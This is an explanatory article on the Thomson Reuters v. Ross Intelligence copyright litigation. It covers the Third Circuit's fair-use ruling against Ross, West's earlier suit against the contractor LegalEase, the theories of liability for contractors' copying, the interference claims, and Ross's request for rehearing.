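The substitution argument is strong because the two companies agreed that they were competitors. The training data argument is more doubtful, because a copyright owner can nearly always say it might have charged for what the defendant did. If every possible licence counts as a market, this factor will nearly always favour the owner. But the price Ross paid LegalEase was at least some evidence of demand.

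Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, called the finding about purpose "puzzling". When Bibas considered the amount taken, he accepted that Ross's users never saw a headnote, but he gave this fact little weight when he considered purpose. The two findings can be reconciled, because a tool can serve the same purpose as its sources without showing them to users, but Sag was right that they are in tension.

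### The Third Circuit's ruling

Ross told the appeals court that its use was "spectacularly transformative", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). Copyright professors filed briefs on both sides, including fifteen who supported Thomson Reuters in Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues' *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (2025). Ritti and Whitford (2026) reported in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that the judges spent much of the June 2026 hearing on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative.

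The court ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September. According to Brinsa, the judges accepted that using headnotes in training was "arguably" a little different from showing them to lawyers. But they found Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best", because both companies used the headnotes to help researchers find relevant law.

Ross had compared itself to Google Books, which scanned whole libraries to build a search tool and won its fair-use case in 2015. The judges replied that Google's tool could lead people to buy the books, while Ross wanted customers to leave Westlaw. They distinguished the software cases much as Bibas had, writing that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying". They said Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions but used headnotes because that was quicker.

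The Third Circuit disagreed with Bibas on the amount taken. He had considered how much of the copied material reached the public, and none did. The Third Circuit asked whether Ross had taken more than it needed, and decided that it had, because it could have managed without any headnotes. Ross had used only 0.08% of them, but this did not help it, since each headnote is a complete work. This removes the tension that Sag had noticed, but future defendants can no longer count on winning this factor by keeping the copied material out of their product's output.

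On market harm, the judges relied on the fact that Ross was building a competing substitute for Westlaw. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that some law firms had switched to Ross and that it advertised prices "in line with" Westlaw's. Ross had said in 2021 that it charged a tiny fraction of Westlaw's price, but a product can be a substitute even if it is much cheaper.

Ross also argued that its product widened access to the law and that a ruling against it would hold back AI. Authors Alliance had made a broader version of this argument in its brief, warning that Bibas's reasoning "could inhibit countless legitimate activities", as quoted by Practice Source.

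The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, welcomed the prospect that the ruling would extend to generative AI, and published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) nine days after the decision. The ruling could plausibly extend that far, because the court treated training as a step towards a product and judged it by the product's purpose. A newspaper could use the same reasoning against a company that trains a chatbot to write news summaries.

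Thomson Reuters itself wrote in its brief that "This is not a generative AI case" and accepted that training on copyrighted work might be fair in other circumstances (Hughes, 2025, *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*). The Third Circuit also stressed that Ross's program was not generative, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The finding that Ross did not need the headnotes may be the hardest to apply to generative AI cases, because a developer that wants to train a model on modern novels has no free source of the same material.

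## LegalEase's part in the lawsuits

West sued LegalEase two years before Thomson Reuters sued Ross. For years LegalEase averaged about 6,000 Westlaw transactions a month. A transaction is any search, or any viewing, printing, downloading or emailing of a document. In July 2017 LegalEase's use began to climb, and it eventually reached about 236,000 transactions a month, according to Thomson Reuters' complaint against Ross. That was nearly five times the average for the hundred highest-earning US law firms.

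At its peak, LegalEase's usage came to more than five transactions a minute, day and night. A large team of drafters could have managed that by hand, so the rate alone does not prove that LegalEase used a bot. West also relied on the fact that some of LegalEase's logins were used to move systematically through the Key Number System. Human drafters following the guides would have produced a somewhat similar pattern. But Bibas included the bot in his account of the basic story, which he said was undisputed.

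According to the complaint, LegalEase said in a July 2017 interview that it was working with "a machine learning legal research firm", which turned out to be Ross, and feeding it "tons and tons of legal research". Thomson Reuters took this to mean Westlaw content, but the phrase could equally describe research by LegalEase's own lawyers, which is what Ross said it had ordered. The interview is better evidence of timing, because it places the work for Ross in the same month that the usage began to rise.

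West ended the subscription with a letter dated 4 January 2018, which took effect on 17 January.

### West v. LegalEase

West sued LegalEase in the federal trial court in Minnesota (case 18-cv-01445). Thomson Reuters' *Notice of Document Subpoena to Morae Global Corporation* (2021), a filing from the later case against Ross, gives the date as 25 May 2018. *The battle to free legal information*, an article in the Canadian legal magazine National Magazine, describes the case as a copyright suit, while Ross later called it a breach of contract suit. West probably made both claims, since the order that ended the case covers both kinds of conduct.

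LegalEase made counterclaims against West. It is unclear what they alleged, because the final order mentions them only in naming the parties.

The two companies settled privately and agreed on the terms of a court order, the *Consent Judgment and Stipulated Permanent Injunction* (2020), which Judge David Doty of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota signed on 5 May 2020. The order forbids LegalEase from storing, reproducing, distributing, displaying or otherwise using Westlaw content. It also forbids LegalEase from sharing Westlaw logins with unauthorised people, using a bot for bulk copying, or passing on content in bulk at a third party's direction. A final clause bans any direct or indirect infringement of West's rights in Westlaw.

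The first ban is so broad that it makes most of the others unnecessary. An ordinary subscriber may keep small portions of Westlaw for a client's case, but LegalEase may not use Westlaw content at all. The order does not exclude judicial opinions from that content, although Thomson Reuters excluded them when it defined the same term in its 2021 subpoena. Read literally, the order would stop LegalEase from using an opinion it had found on Westlaw, but not the same opinion from another source. The order also binds LegalEase's past and future contractors, who seem to include Morae Global.

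The judge permanently dismissed all the claims, so West could not bring them against LegalEase again, but he kept the power to enforce the order. Each side paid its own legal costs. The order contains no finding or admission that LegalEase infringed a copyright or broke its contract. It mentions no payment, though the private settlement may have included one.

West also got permission to keep copies of the documents and transcripts it received during the case. Ordinarily, a protective order, which limits what parties may do with each other's confidential material, might have required West to return or destroy them.

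### The lawsuit against Ross

Thomson Reuters sued Ross on 6 May 2020, the day after Doty signed the order. The complaint accused LegalEase of copying Westlaw unlawfully and breaking its contract at Ross's direction. LegalEase was not a defendant this time, so it did not have to file an answer, but its chief executive, Tariq Hafeez, objected publicly. National Magazine reported that he "strongly disagrees with the characterization of LegalEase made in the lawsuit" but did not specify which parts he disputed.

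In its 2021 counterclaims, Ross Intelligence objected to how Thomson Reuters had obtained its evidence. Ross said West had used the Minnesota case to get information from LegalEase and from Ross, which was not a party to that case. The protective order covered this information. Ross said Thomson Reuters believed the information supported its new complaint, and had sued without first asking the Minnesota court to lift the restrictions.

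The consent judgment does not fully answer this objection. It let West keep the documents but did not mention using them in another case, and Ross had not agreed to the judgment. Much of the complaint could have come from West's own usage records and the interview. But the complaint also alleged that Ross had received "tens of thousands of documents" from LegalEase, which West is unlikely to have learned from its own records. Still, Ross did not base any of its listed defences on the protective order, and Bibas did not mention the dispute in 2023. Thomson Reuters could also have asked for the same documents again once it had sued Ross.

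Ross also argued that it had acted in good faith on information from LegalEase's staff and had reasonably believed that its actions were legal. It said that LegalEase was at fault if anyone had broken the law. Ross raised these defences against the claim that it had induced LegalEase to break its contract, because Ross was still asking the court to dismiss the copyright claim.

Ross also argued in its defence that Thomson Reuters would be recovering twice for the same breach, since West had already settled with LegalEase. This is hard to assess without knowing whether LegalEase paid anything. If LegalEase did compensate West for lost subscription fees, Thomson Reuters would have a weaker case for collecting them from Ross.

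Ross was already going out of business when it filed these counterclaims. National Magazine reported that the founders had announced the search service would close on 31 January 2021, six days after the filing. They blamed Westlaw for using "every weapon available to it to destroy us".

Thomson Reuters continued to collect evidence about the memos, and on 26 October 2021 it gave notice that it would subpoena Morae Global, LegalEase's subcontractor. The subpoena defined documents to include emails, chat messages, source code and server logs. The source code and logs could help show whether anyone had run a bot, and from which accounts. Morae Global had to explain what had happened to any relevant document it no longer had.

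The subpoena defined Ross's "training data" to include both the memos and Westlaw content. Ross denied training on Westlaw content, so the definition assumed a disputed fact that Thomson Reuters still had to prove.

### How Ross could answer for a contractor's work

Since LegalEase and Morae Global wrote the memos, Thomson Reuters had to explain why Ross should be liable. It offered three theories, and in 2023 Bibas sent all of them to a jury.

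The simplest theory was direct liability for the copies of the memos that Ross itself had made. Ross did not dispute making them, but they infringed only if the memos contained protected expression from Westlaw, because "making a copy of a non-copy is not copyright infringement".

This theory does not depend on what Ross knew, so relying on LegalEase in good faith is not a defence.

To prove contributory liability, Thomson Reuters had to show that Ross knew LegalEase was infringing and either induced the infringement or materially contributed to it. Bibas thought there was strong evidence that Ross knew LegalEase was using Westlaw, but lawyers use Westlaw every day without infringing. Ross had evidence that it did not know of any infringement and had never specifically told LegalEase to use Westlaw.

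Thomson Reuters argued that once LegalEase had broken its subscription contract, everything it did on Westlaw was infringement, so if Ross knew about the breach, it also knew about the infringement. Bibas replied that this "mangles the interaction between licenses and copyright infringement". A subscriber who lends a colleague a password, for example, breaks the contract without copying a headnote.

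The third theory was vicarious liability, which requires a direct financial interest in the infringement and the ability to supervise or control it. Ross did not contest the financial interest, since it used the memos to train its main product. The parties disputed control, which depended on whether Ross had the "practical ability" to stop the infringement. Thomson Reuters had testimony that Ross dictated LegalEase's practices, while Ross had evidence that LegalEase was secretive and resisted micromanagement. Both could be true, because a customer can specify a memo's format in detail without knowing how the contractor finds the material.

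Bibas resolved part of this in February 2025 by holding that Ross had directly infringed the 2,243 headnotes, as the ABA Journal reported. For those headnotes, Thomson Reuters no longer needed to show what Ross knew or controlled. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross also chose not to contest on appeal that the contractors' actions were attributable to it. Ross conceded this only for the appeal, so it may be able to raise the issue again at trial.

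The two indirect theories could still matter because the contractors may have copied much more of Westlaw than they put in the memos. Ross made no copies of material it never received, so it could be liable for that copying only through LegalEase and Morae Global.

### The three interference claims

Thomson Reuters also accused Ross of tortious interference, which means inducing someone to break a contract with a third party. It argued that Ross had induced LegalEase to break Westlaw's subscription terms by helping to build a competing product, using a bot and sharing passwords.

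In 2020 the copyright lawyer Jason Bloom thought the claim over LegalEase's agreement might succeed even if the copyright claim failed. He said it could be valid if Ross "knowingly caused LegalEase to breach" the agreement, according to Haynes Boone's *Jason Bloom in IP Magazine*. Bibas's 2023 ruling made this harder, because he threw out the claim about the competing product.

He did so because federal copyright law preempts, or displaces, state-law claims that protect equivalent rights. Nearly every state-law claim has some element that a copyright claim lacks, so a court asks whether the difference changes what the claim is about. For example, a claim that the defendant interfered with the plaintiff's licensing contracts by copying the licensed work is still about copying.

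Bibas matched the parts of the competing-product clause to copyright law. Copyright already gives an owner control over selling, distributing and displaying a work. The ban on using Westlaw as a component of other material resembles an owner's control over adaptations. The clause also restricts copying in bulk or for a substitute product, both of which matter in deciding fair use. Bibas concluded that the clause, though worded as a limit on competition, was aimed at copying.

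Thomson Reuters cited cases in which courts had allowed contract claims over restrictions on how a customer used a product. Bibas accepted that a contract can restrict use but said this clause restricted copying. That distinction is less clear than he suggested, because the clause bans transferring data "in any way that could be used to replace" Westlaw, which depends partly on what the recipient does with the data. His reasoning could also have weakened any claim West had made against LegalEase under the same clause, but that case was already over.

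The bot and password claims survived because copyright law does not give Thomson Reuters a right to keep software off its network or to decide who logs in. Thomson Reuters could use the bot claim to recover for the running of the bot, but not for the copying the bot did. Bibas then considered what Thomson Reuters would have to prove.

| What Thomson Reuters must prove | Bibas's ruling in 2023 |
|---|---|
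| LegalEase had a contract with Westlaw | Undisputed |
| Ross knew about the contract and its terms | For trial |
| Ross's intentional act was a significant cause of the breach | For trial |
| Ross had no justification | For trial |
| The breach harmed Thomson Reuters | Established |

The harm was the subscription fees that LegalEase avoided. Without a bot or shared logins, it would have needed more subscriptions or longer ones. Ross objected only that these were the same losses as in the copyright claim, but Bibas thought they were different, because Westlaw would have lost the fees even if the copying had been lawful.

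A good deal of evidence suggested that Ross knew something about Westlaw's terms. An investor had sent Ross a copy, and its executives had discussed specific provisions by email. Ross replied that much of this evidence dated from well after its dealings with LegalEase. It also said it had seen only Westlaw's Canadian agreement and never LegalEase's own contract, which might have had different terms. Thomson Reuters answered that the agreements were public, materially the same and seldom changed.

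Even if Ross knew the terms, it may not have known that LegalEase was breaking them, which seems to be the weakest part of Thomson Reuters' claim. Ross wanted the memos and probably knew that LegalEase was using Westlaw, but Bibas found it "far less clear" that Ross knew about a bot or shared passwords. A customer can't easily tell from a finished memo how many people used one login to write it.

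On justification, Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had hired LegalEase to get around its refusal to grant Ross a licence. Bibas was not convinced this was enough, since exploiting a loophole is not always against the rules. He left the question to the jury because the answer depended on what Ross had done.

### The case after the appeal

The Third Circuit heard the appeal before any trial and considered only originality and fair use. A jury therefore still has to decide the bot and password claims, contributory and vicarious liability, the remaining headnotes, and the amount of any damages. ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists the 2023 opinion as partly vacated, but the later rulings dealt with copyright and fair use, so Bibas's decision on interference probably still stands.

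A trial would now be harder for Ross. If a jury finds that Ross copied more of the headnotes, Ross would struggle to argue fair use, since it used them in the same product and for the same purpose as the others. It could still argue that particular headnotes are too close to the opinions to be original.

Within days of the appeal ruling, Ross announced that it intended to go to the Supreme Court, according to *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026) from PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases. Ross then decided to return to the Third Circuit first. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026) reports that on 7 October Ross asked for an extension until 3 November to request a rehearing en banc, meaning by the full court instead of a panel of three. Thomson Reuters did not oppose the extension.

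Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reported that Ross has since filed that request, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question". Federal appeals courts rarely grant such requests. Bibas is a Third Circuit judge who was temporarily sitting in the trial court, so he could not take part in a rehearing of his own decision.

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a decision on the request or of a settlement. If the court refuses, Ross will have 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.
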